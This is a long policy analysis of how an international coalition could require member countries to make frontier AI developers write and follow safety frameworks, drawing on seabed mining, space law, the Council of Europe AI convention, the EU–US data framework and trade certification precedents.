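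The opinion is less strict about timing than a coalition might want to be. A country doesn't need its law in place before the company signs a contract with the Authority, but it must have the law in place while the contract is in force. Under the same rule, a country with no frontier developers could join a coalition first and legislate later, but a country whose developers were already training models would have to legislate before joining or be in breach from its first day.

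#### Who pays for damage

In the seabed system, a country has to pay only if it failed in its own duty, the company caused damage, and the country's failure led to that damage. The country claiming compensation has to prove the link between the failure and the damage, which cannot be presumed.

Suppose a Canadian developer's model helps someone attack a hospital network in Norway and causes $500 million in damage. The developer pays $300 million before it goes bankrupt. If Canada's authority had supervised the developer properly, Canada would owe nothing, and Norway would bear the remaining $200 million. If the authority had ignored a report that a promised safeguard was missing, Canada could owe the $200 million. Norway would first have to prove that the authority could have made the developer install the safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the attack.

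The Chamber recognized that victims could go uncompensated and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. A coalition could ask developers to pay into a similar fund. This would cost governments little, and it might make them more willing to accept a duty to enforce frameworks, because victims could seek compensation from the fund instead of from them.

Canada could also be in breach without any damage. The seabed convention makes a country liable only when there is damage, but customary law doesn't require it. If Canada ignored a skipped trial and nobody was hurt, it would owe no compensation. It would still have to stop neglecting its duty, and any coalition member could complain because Canada owed that duty to the whole coalition.

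#### Companies that choose a lenient country

The seabed rules apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring states. The Chamber supported this because mining companies might otherwise set up subsidiaries in developing countries to get easier rules. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", like the countries whose flags shipowners use to avoid stricter laws.

If a coalition defined a home country only by where a company has its headquarters, an AI developer could likewise move its head office to a lenient country and keep its researchers and data centres where they were. The seabed system partly prevents this. If a company has the nationality of one country but another country or its nationals control it, both countries may have to sponsor it, and each can be liable for the full damage. A coalition could similarly hold a second member responsible when that member's nationals control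 the developer.

#### What mining has that AI lacks

Most rules for seabed mining come from outside the company. The International Seabed Authority writes regulations, agrees to each contract and supervises the work, and countries may set stricter environmental rules but not weaker ones. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own safety framework, so seabed sponsorship works as a model only if the coalition also agrees on the minimum that frameworks must contain.

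A miner also needs a sponsor and a contract before it starts. Without them, it has no legal right to the minerals under the convention, so it has a good reason to accept supervision. A developer can train a frontier model without permission from any international body, and it owns the result.

Even in mining, this advantage depends on countries taking part. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine the Area without a contract from the Authority. A coalition without the United States would have the same trouble with frontier developers, most of which are already American.

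### Authorizing and supervising a space company

Countries accepted more responsibility for what private companies do in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of non-governmental entities. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate country.

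Many space lawyers read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as an exception to the default rule, so that a private company's acts in space count as its country's own. Others think the country only has to supervise the company diligently. The treaty's text supports the stricter reading, because it has no exemption like the one for seabed sponsors that have taken appropriate measures. If a coalition that included Canada copied Article VI, then under the stricter reading Canada would be in breach as soon as a Canadian developer skipped a promised test.

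A separate 1972 convention sets a stricter rule for damage. A country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the country was careful. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. That satellite belonged to a government, but the rule also covers private ones.

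For AI, the more useful part of Article VI is its combination of authorization and supervision. The United States does both through licences, and one of these led to something very close to a duty for a company to follow its own framework. In 2012 the satellite company DISH filed a plan with the Federal Communications Commission, promising to move an old satellite 300 kilometres above its working orbit at the end of its life. The commission approved the plan. DISH ran short of fuel, raised the satellite by only about 122 kilometres, and in 2023 agreed to pay $150,000. The satellite hadn't hit anything, and DISH had written the promise itself, but the commission had approved it and could check whether DISH had kept it.

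SB 53 does not require the state to approve companies' frameworks. If California's attorney general had to approve them, he could reject a promise to use "methods we consider appropriate" before the company relied on it. But he would need expert staff, and a company that broke no promises could later defend a weak framework by saying that the state had approved it.

Other features of space law would be much harder to transfer to AI. Governments can track a satellite from the ground, but they often can't see whether a company tested a model. They also accepted Article VI when they carried out nearly all space activity themselves, so taking responsibility for companies added little to their obligations. The home countries of AI developers would be accepting responsibility for an industry that is already large and, in the United States, almost entirely private.

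### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to a treaty on this subject, but it lets countries decide how far to cover private companies. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when anyone develops or uses AI. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each country to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each country must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

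The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026. They include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China, South Korea or the UAE. If the EU's signature is counted for France, the signatories are home to 13 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments.

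Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, so it was not yet in force.

The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations under Article 3(1)(b):

| Party | Date | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024 | Apply the convention's main chapters |
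| Ukraine | May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures, which it doesn't name |
| EU | May 2026 | Apply the main chapters through the AI Act |

The EU's declaration is the most interesting one for a coalition because it names the domestic law through which the EU will carry out its promise, so other parties can read that law to see what the EU has promised. The declaration also covers companies that offer or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so the promise concerns OpenAI as well as Mistral. But it refers to placing systems on the market, making them available and using them, and doesn't mention training them. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models in testing therefore also affects what the EU has promised internationally.

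Ukraine's declaration shows the weakness of letting countries choose. If the United States ratified the convention and declared that the White House Accord was its "appropriate measure", other parties could object that this didn't fit the convention's purpose, but the convention provides for no fines and no court that could overrule the declaration. Parties mainly have to report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done.

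A coalition could borrow the convention's public declaration but drop the open-ended option. Each member would name its law, the authority that enforces it and the companies it covers. The convention's content is much less useful, because it doesn't require developers to write safety frameworks or set thresholds. The convention also generally excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

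### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The Data Privacy Framework of July 2023 is the current version of the arrangement that lets American companies receive personal data from the EU in return for privacy promises the FTC can enforce. EU law otherwise restricts transfers to countries that lack adequate protection.

In return, the EU issues an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A company that stops following the principles can be removed from the list of participants. If the Commission withdraws its decision or a court annuls it, every company on the list loses the benefit, even if it follows the principles. American companies that comply therefore have a reason to want their government to keep its promises too.

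#### What the FTC enforced

The most informative enforcement record comes from Safe Harbor, the first of three such arrangements, which began in 2000. The FTC brought no cases under it for nine years, then about forty before it ended in 2015. Most were against companies that claimed to participate when they had never joined or had let their membership lapse. Only a few, including one against Google in 2011, concerned how a company had handled people's data.

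A regulator can find a lapsed membership by comparing a company's website with a public list, but it has to investigate to find out whether the company misused data. If developers made a standard pledge to follow their frameworks, the FTC would probably begin with the same kind of easy case. It would soon notice a company that falsely claimed to have made the pledge, but it might take years to notice one that had made it and then skipped an uplift trial.

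#### What the courts struck down

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, mainly because of US surveillance. Companies that had kept their promises lost the benefit of these arrangements because of their government's actions.

For the current framework, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that this court wasn't independent and that the United States still collected data in bulk. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and he appealed in October. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reported in May that the EU's highest court would hear the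 appeal at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

Meanwhile, some of the American institutions behind the deal have weakened. In January 2025, three of the five members of the board that oversees the framework's safeguards lost their posts, leaving it without a quorum and disrupting its annual review, according to Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*. All three were Democrats. The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC can no longer be independent of the president. The privacy group noyb, whose founder brought the two successful challenges, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. EU and US officials responsible for the framework disagreed, saying in November that the ruling did not threaten it, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

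The officials have an interest in preserving their agreement and noyb has one in ending it, so neither view settles the dispute. The dispute matters for safety frameworks whoever is right about data. If the FTC enforced developers' pledges, a president who wanted to protect a company could pressure the commissioners. Other members of a coalition would have to decide whether they could rely on an authority open to that pressure.

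#### What a coalition could borrow

Besides the enforceable pledge, a coalition could borrow the idea of a benefit that other countries can withdraw. The test of "essentially equivalent" protection would also be useful for South Korea, the EU and others whose laws protect against severe AI risks by other means. Privacy law shows that governments can apply such a test without demanding identical laws, although courts have twice disagreed with how the Commission applied it.

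Each AI developer would commit to its own framework, so the pledges would be less uniform than those of the American companies on the data list, which all commit to the same principles.

The benefit has to be valuable enough to change a government's behaviour, but withdrawing such a benefit also hurts the countries that gave it. Scott reports that Alex Greenstein, who runs the data framework for the US Commerce Department, has described a $9.8 trillion economic relationship that depends heavily on data transfers. A court, not the Commission, ended the arrangement both times, and the Commission negotiated a replacement after each annulment. A coalition that offered the United States something equally valuable would have the same difficulty withdrawing it.

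## Drafting, checking and enforcing the entry condition

A coalition could withdraw a benefit more easily if its agreement stated what each member must do and what happens if a member fails to do it. Most of this depends on how the coalition words its entry condition. A government could meet a weak condition by writing a letter to its companies, while a strong one might require it to set up a regulator.

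### Four versions of the condition

The draft clauses below are ordered from weak to strong. They all refer to frontier developers "based in its territory". An agreement should define "frontier developer" by computing power and spending as well as revenue.

#### A request to companies

*Each member shall ask every frontier developer based in its territory to publish a safety framework.*

At admission, a government could show that it had met this clause with a letter or public statement asking its companies to act. It would be in breach only if it had never asked, so it would remain in good standing even if every company ignored the request. The mixed response to the Seoul commitments suggests that only some companies would comply.

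#### A law that requires publication

*Each member shall have in force a law that requires every frontier developer based in its territory to publish a safety framework and every change to it.*

The applicant country would submit the law and a list of the developers it covers, with a link to each framework. The country would be in breach if it repealed the law or exempted a developer. Other members could check all of this remotely.

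A company could still publish a demanding framework and ignore it without breaking the law, unless it had deceived someone. But this clause gives companies little reason to weaken their frameworks, because the law doesn't penalize a broken promise.

#### A law that makes companies follow their frameworks

*Each member shall have in force, and make proper efforts to enforce, a law that requires every frontier developer based in its territory to write, publish and follow a safety framework.*

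An applicant country would have an obligation of result to have the law and an obligation of conduct to enforce it. It would have to show the binding sections of the law, the penalties, and an authority that can demand companies' records. The country would be in breach if it had no such law, or if its authority ignored credible evidence that a company had broken its framework.

This is the weakest version that makes a country answerable for how it treats a company that breaks a promise. It is also the first version in which there is a serious risk that companies will promise less. The agreement should at least bar developers from changing the rules for a model after they have begun testing it.

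#### Minimum content and an authority that reviews it

*Each member shall also ensure that its law sets the minimum content listed in the annex, and that an independent authority reviews every framework against it and can order changes.*

The applicant would also have to show that the authority has experts and a budget, and has completed some reviews. A country without frontier developers could review a foreign company's published framework as a trial. A member would be in breach if its authority never reviewed a framework, or accepted one that lacked something listed in the annex.

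The annex might require a condition for halting development, a named person who can stop a release, and any thresholds the members have agreed on. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) recommend that certification schemes emphasize governance criteria that will stay useful and adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. A coalition could do this by putting the requirement for a named person in the agreement itself and the thresholds in an annex that members can update without a new treaty.

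The main drawback is the staff it takes. Most countries have few officials who can judge a biology test, so smaller members would probably need to share reviewers.

### What the United States, the EU and South Korea would meet

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

| Version | United States | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes, if California's law counts | Yes, through the Code of Practice | Arguably, as host of the summit where Naver and Samsung promised frameworks |
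| Law requiring publication | Only in California | Not literally: the AI Office gets the full text, the public at most a summary | No |
| Law requiring companies to follow their frameworks | Only in California | Only if the coalition accepts Article 55 and the Code as equivalent | No |
| Minimum content and review | No: California lists ten topics, but nobody has to approve what companies write | Closest of the three, if the coalition accepts the Code as equivalent | No: the ministry receives reports on risk, but the law requires no framework |

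The EU comes closest to meeting the strongest version of the entry condition but fails the much weaker publication clause, because its system relies on a regulator rather than on the public. A coalition that wanted the EU as a member would have to let a country make up for publishing less by supervising more. It could still insist on a public summary of every framework, which would require little change from the EU.

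The American column depends on whether the coalition counts state laws. International law would treat California's failures as failures by the United States, so there is a case for counting California's laws too. But the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, so it would be citing as proof a law it might prefer did not exist. The coalition should at least ask the federal government to commit in writing not to challenge California's SB 53.

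The federal government's measures wouldn't satisfy even the request clause. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and doesn't mention testing directly.

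### Checking the country rather than the company

The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, gives each country one set of ratings for whether it has the right laws and another for whether those laws work. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second. A coalition on AI would need to make the same two judgments, and could base them on four kinds of evidence.

#### The law's text

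Reviewers should read the law's binding sections, because summaries can be misleading. They could also ask the applicant's officials what would happen if a developer promised an uplift trial, skipped it and released the model. The officials should be able to say which section the authority would use, which records it could demand and what the largest fine is. If they can't, the law probably isn't ready to use.

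#### A staffed authority

The coalition would ask how many of the authority's staff work on frontier models, how many can read a technical evaluation, whether the authority can enter a company's offices, and who can overrule it. In Canada or the UAE, where the government has invested in a developer, who can overrule the authority could matter more than the authority's budget.

#### Cases opened

A country that has opened no cases may have careful companies or an idle authority. The number of routine checks tells the coalition more. Suppose a country's developers release twelve models a year and skip a promised test for one of them. If the authority checks the records of three releases chosen at random, its chance of finding the missing test that year is:

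3 ÷ 12 = 25%

If the same thing happens every year for four years, the chance of finding at least one of the four missing tests is:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

An authority that made no checks and waited for complaints could go four years without finding a breach, and its report would look the same as one from a country whose companies had all followed their frameworks.

#### Reports to other members

Each member would report yearly on its checks, the cases it opened and why it closed any. Members would also need some evidence from outside the government under review. The governments that signed the Paris Call plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color. A coalition could require each authority to say how many whistleblower reports it received and how long it took to act on them. It could also let employees write to the coalition directly if the authority ignored them.

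### What secrecy rules would withhold

The member's own law may forbid it to share the most useful evidence, as California's and the EU's rules both do to some extent.

National security poses a harder problem because the rules themselves may be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and security rules partly because outsiders can't tell a secret rule from no rule at all. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so other countries might not know which models the United States considers dangerous enough to watch.

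The US government has also acted firmly against companies without explaining its rules. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. That may have been good for safety. But if the United States applied to join a coalition, the episode would prove that the government can intervene, not that it would do so the next time a company broke its framework.

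The simplest answer is to count only law that every member can read. A country may keep additional secret rules, but it can't use them to meet the entry condition. For individual cases, the coalition could ask for facts that give little away:

- that a company ran a promised biology test, on which date and under whose supervision, without the questions or the results
- that an evaluator from another member, with the necessary clearance, has inspected the security of the model weights
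- that the authority has opened a case, and under which section of the law, without the company's name until the case ends
- how many models a government has designated as dangerous, without naming them

Some countries would find even this too demanding. The coalition would then have to decide whether it trusted the country enough to admit it without the evidence, and it should record any such admission.

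### A skipped test and a year of inaction

Suppose Canada has joined a coalition. On 1 March 2028 a Canadian developer releases a model without running the uplift trial it promised in its framework. On 15 March an employee sends the Canadian authority emails in which managers cancel the trial. The authority acknowledges the emails but does nothing for a year. In March 2029 the employee contacts Norway, another member.

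#### If Canada owed a result

The outcome depends on which result Canada promised. If it promised only to have a law, Canada could answer a notice of breach from Norway with a copy of the statute, and the coalition would never consider suspension.

If Canada had guaranteed that its developers would follow their frameworks, it would have been in breach since 1 March 2028, and Norway could have sent its notice the next day. Canada's explanation would hardly matter unless it showed that the framework didn't promise the trial. The other members could then suspend Canada and end its benefits, even if Canada's authority had fined the company within a week.

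Such a guarantee would also give the Canadian government an incentive to defend the company against the other members instead of investigating it, because the government could escape blame only by arguing that the company had kept its promise.

#### If Canada owed proper efforts

A duty of conduct reverses that incentive, because a thorough investigation is Canada's best defence. But the process takes longer. A coalition might run it like this:

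1. On 1 April 2029 Norway sends a notice to Canada and to the coalition's secretariat. It doesn't have to prove that the company skipped the trial, only that the Canadian authority had credible evidence and didn't act.
2. Canada has 60 days, until 31 May, to explain.
3. Three experts from other members read the authority's file and report within 90 days, by 29 August.
4. In September the members vote on whether to suspend Canada.
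5. If the authority still hasn't investigated by 1 January 2030, Canada loses its remaining benefits.

The outcome depends on how Canada explains the authority's inaction. Canada might say that the authority had only four inspectors and they were busy. This is a poor excuse, since Canada had to show that it had a properly staffed authority as a condition of entry. Canada could also say that the authority is independent and no minister can give it orders. This doesn't help either, because the authority's inaction is legally Canada's own.

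Canada would have a better defence if the authority had examined the company's other tests and found them as good as the trial. The experts would look for a 2028 note recording this decision. If they found only an acknowledgement of the emails, Canada would be in breach.

The agreement needs its own voting rule for the fourth step. Under the general law of treaties, the other parties must all agree before they can jointly suspend a treaty with a country that has seriously broken it, so a single ally of Canada could block the decision. A two-thirds vote of the other parties would be more practical.

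The members could take away Canada's vote first, and then benefits such as trade preferences or shared computing. They should keep sending it warnings about dangerous incidents, because an uninformed Canada would make everyone less safe. They should restore everything once Canada's authority has completed a proper investigation, whatever the authority decides about the company.

This process would end 22 months after the release, when the model might already be obsolete. The coalition could speed it up by adding fixed deadlines to the duty of conduct. If each authority had to open a file within 30 days of a credible report and give a written decision within six months, Canada would have been in breach by mid-April 2028. Norway could have shown the breach by citing two dates, without judging anyone's science. An authority could still open a file and write a poor decision, but the other authorities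 could then read and criticize it.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

The 2023 jurisdictional certification proposal is the most developed plan for judging countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose oversight met international standards. Trager and colleagues describe the plan as extending a system of standards, licences and liability to the whole world. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, presents it as a response to the many jurisdictions that have started to regulate AI separately.

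Besides banning imports that embody AI from uncertified countries, participating countries could stop exporting specialized hardware, such as advanced chips, to them. Certification could require a country to adopt both measures. Each new member would then apply them to the countries still outside, so the pressure to join would grow as more countries joined.

The United States already does something similar in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation regulators, not their airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States, whatever their own safety records. Mexico changed its law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

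This shows that a country will repair its regulator when its companies are losing business. It also shows that companies can lose business when they have done nothing wrong. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country would lose customers because of its government, though this would give it a strong reason to lobby that government.

The plan faces at least four objections.

#### A certificate can be empty

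Cihon and colleagues find that certification commonly fails in two ways. The certified practice may exist mostly on paper, or it may be real but fail to achieve the scheme's goals. They wrote about certifying AI systems, people and organizations, but both failures could occur with countries. A country might have a law that nobody enforces, or vigorously enforce frameworks that contain very little.

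#### Customs officers can't see AI in a product

An official can test a car for a banned chemical but can't tell by inspecting it whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Importers would have to declare which models their suppliers used, and many wouldn't know. A ban on the AI service itself would be easier to apply, because the buyer knows which model it is paying for.

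#### Trade law limits such bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) members generally have to treat similar goods from different countries alike, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting health or security. One dispute involved a measure much like jurisdictional certification. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own and excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught using turtle-safe methods. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective to its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

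The ruling concerned shrimp and turtles, and an AI case could turn out differently. The ruling still suggests that a coalition should accept equivalent laws and negotiate seriously before it restricts trade. The Appellate Body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a coalition might never get a final ruling.

#### The threat is weakest against the United States

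This seems to me the most serious of the four, and a legal answer isn't enough. Companies all over the world use American models, so a country that banned every product made with them would cut itself off from much of the economy. It could hardly threaten to withhold chips either, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. Trade measures could put pressure on a country with one ambitious developer and a large export industry, but they would work against the United States only if a very large group of countries acted together and accepted the economic damage.

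### What governments signed in September and November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments signed two declarations on frontier AI. A coalition could build on either.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first on 21 September. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatures from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the UAE. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea have not signed.

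President Macron of France organized the second, the Paris Call of 9 November, which governments and companies signed together. Reports disagree about whether Japan signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that the French presidency named the same six countries as signatories and mentioned Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone only as participants. But Global News counted Japan among the first to endorse the call.

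The Dutch government's published version of the declaration lists all nine, which settles the matter. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone most likely signed shortly after the first lists came out, since the declaration remained open. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" (translated by NDTV, 2026).

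| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the Commission's president | Nine governments, with ten companies and four civil-society groups at launch |
| What developers should do | Write transparent safety protocols, test before deployment, admit independent evaluators | Disclose capabilities and known risks, admit independent experts, be able to shut models down |
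| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents | Build a common evaluation framework, share warnings, clarify liability for large-scale harm |
| New institution | UN members should explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation on incidents |
| Duty to make frameworks binding | None | None |

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both. Of these, only Canada is home to a company that made the Seoul commitments.

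#### What the September call would need

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but don't say who would make it mandatory. To turn this demand into an entry condition, the leaders would themselves have to promise that each signatory will have a law requiring developers to write and follow a framework that includes such tests.

They would also have to agree on which models the law covers. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency or binding testing regime. Someone would also need the power to refuse a country, because at present any leader may endorse the text.

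Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Such a body could eventually do the checking described above. Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He told the news agency AWP that the EU and the United States could hold developers to account now under existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

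His objection is a good argument against waiting for a new institution. It is weaker against an entry condition, which depends on domestic laws. Countries could pass and enforce those laws while they negotiated, and the coalition could later count that record toward entry.

#### What the Paris Call would need

The Paris Call is closer in one respect, because developers themselves signed it. They promised to strengthen internal oversight and let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. According to ABC Color, signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a common repository. This would help members compare what companies promised with what they tested.

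But a joint signature doesn't make a government responsible for its companies. Six of the ten companies come from countries whose governments hadn't signed: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

An entry condition would need a separate chapter in which each government named its law and the authority that enforces it. It would also need consequences, but Libnanews reports that the French presidency's announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. The promise to clarify liability, including for cross-border harm, is a useful start. It could settle who compensates Norway when a Canadian model helps someone attack a Norwegian hospital, though it would not settle what Canada owes for failing to supervise the company.

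Each declaration gives a coalition only part of what it would want for Mistral. France signed in Paris but can't enforce the EU's rules for frontier models. Von der Leyen, who signed in September, leads the European Commission, which can enforce them, but her signature on a political statement doesn't bind the EU.

### If the condition keeps the United States out

The best argument against an entry condition is that most leading AI developers are American, so if the United States refused the condition, it would not cover most of the companies it was written for.

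The United States has already signalled such a refusal. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, the day after the September call, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States also leads its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that 24 parties had joined by the end of its June summit. The EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, all represented among the September signatories, joined at that summit. China has a rival project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

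Governments can get some of the benefits of cooperation from other groups, such as Pax Silica, whose declaration isn't binding. A safety coalition would have to offer something those groups don't, such as early warnings or shared evaluations.

#### A deadline after entry

The coalition could admit the United States at once and give it two years to pass a federal law. If the two years began in January 2027, they would cover all of the next Congress and almost all of Trump's remaining term. During that time the United States would take part in discussions and receive warnings, but it would get the more valuable benefits only after passing the law.

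Countries often extend deadlines. WTO members gave the least developed countries until 2006 to apply most of the organization's rules on intellectual property, and have since extended the deadline to 2013, then 2021, then 2034. They had good reasons to be patient with poor countries, but members of an AI coalition would have an even stronger motive to be patient with the United States, because they would fear losing access to its models.

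The agreement should therefore make membership end automatically on the deadline unless the other members vote to extend it. The members would then have to defend an extension publicly, instead of failing to expel anyone.

A deadline helps a government that wants the law but has a slow legislature, and does little with a president who rejects the law itself. It could become useful if Congress moved towards something like the FRONTIER Act, since supporters could then point to the benefits of entry.

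#### Duties based on market access

The other response is to apply the condition to every developer that sells in a member's territory. American companies would then have to follow their frameworks in those markets whatever the US government decided, as the EU already expects under its rules.

The members would not need an enormous market for this to work. Take the developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, for which a six-week delay to run a promised test costs $200 million. If it faces one such delay a year, leaving the coalition's markets becomes more expensive than waiting once those markets provide more than:

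$200 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.5% of its revenue

With four delays a year, the figure is 2%. A coalition with a few large economies would easily pass that.

However, the company could launch on time in the United States and wait six weeks only in the coalition. That would cost it less and still comply with any rule that covered only sales to members. An attacker in America could then use the dangerous model against a hospital in Norway. To prevent this, members could require a developer to follow its framework for every model it releases anywhere, as a condition of selling any model to them. The US government would probably call that an attempt to regulate American companies at home, and it could retaliate.

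Market countries would also struggle to check promises about development or internal use, especially if the US government forbade a company to hand over the evidence.

Market access is therefore the better response while the United States refuses, and the deadline becomes useful if the United States changes its mind. A coalition could offer both from the start. The rules would apply to American sales immediately, and the United States could take over supervising its own developers once it had a law that the other members accepted. American companies would then have a reason to want the law, because they would deal with one regulator at home instead of several abroad.
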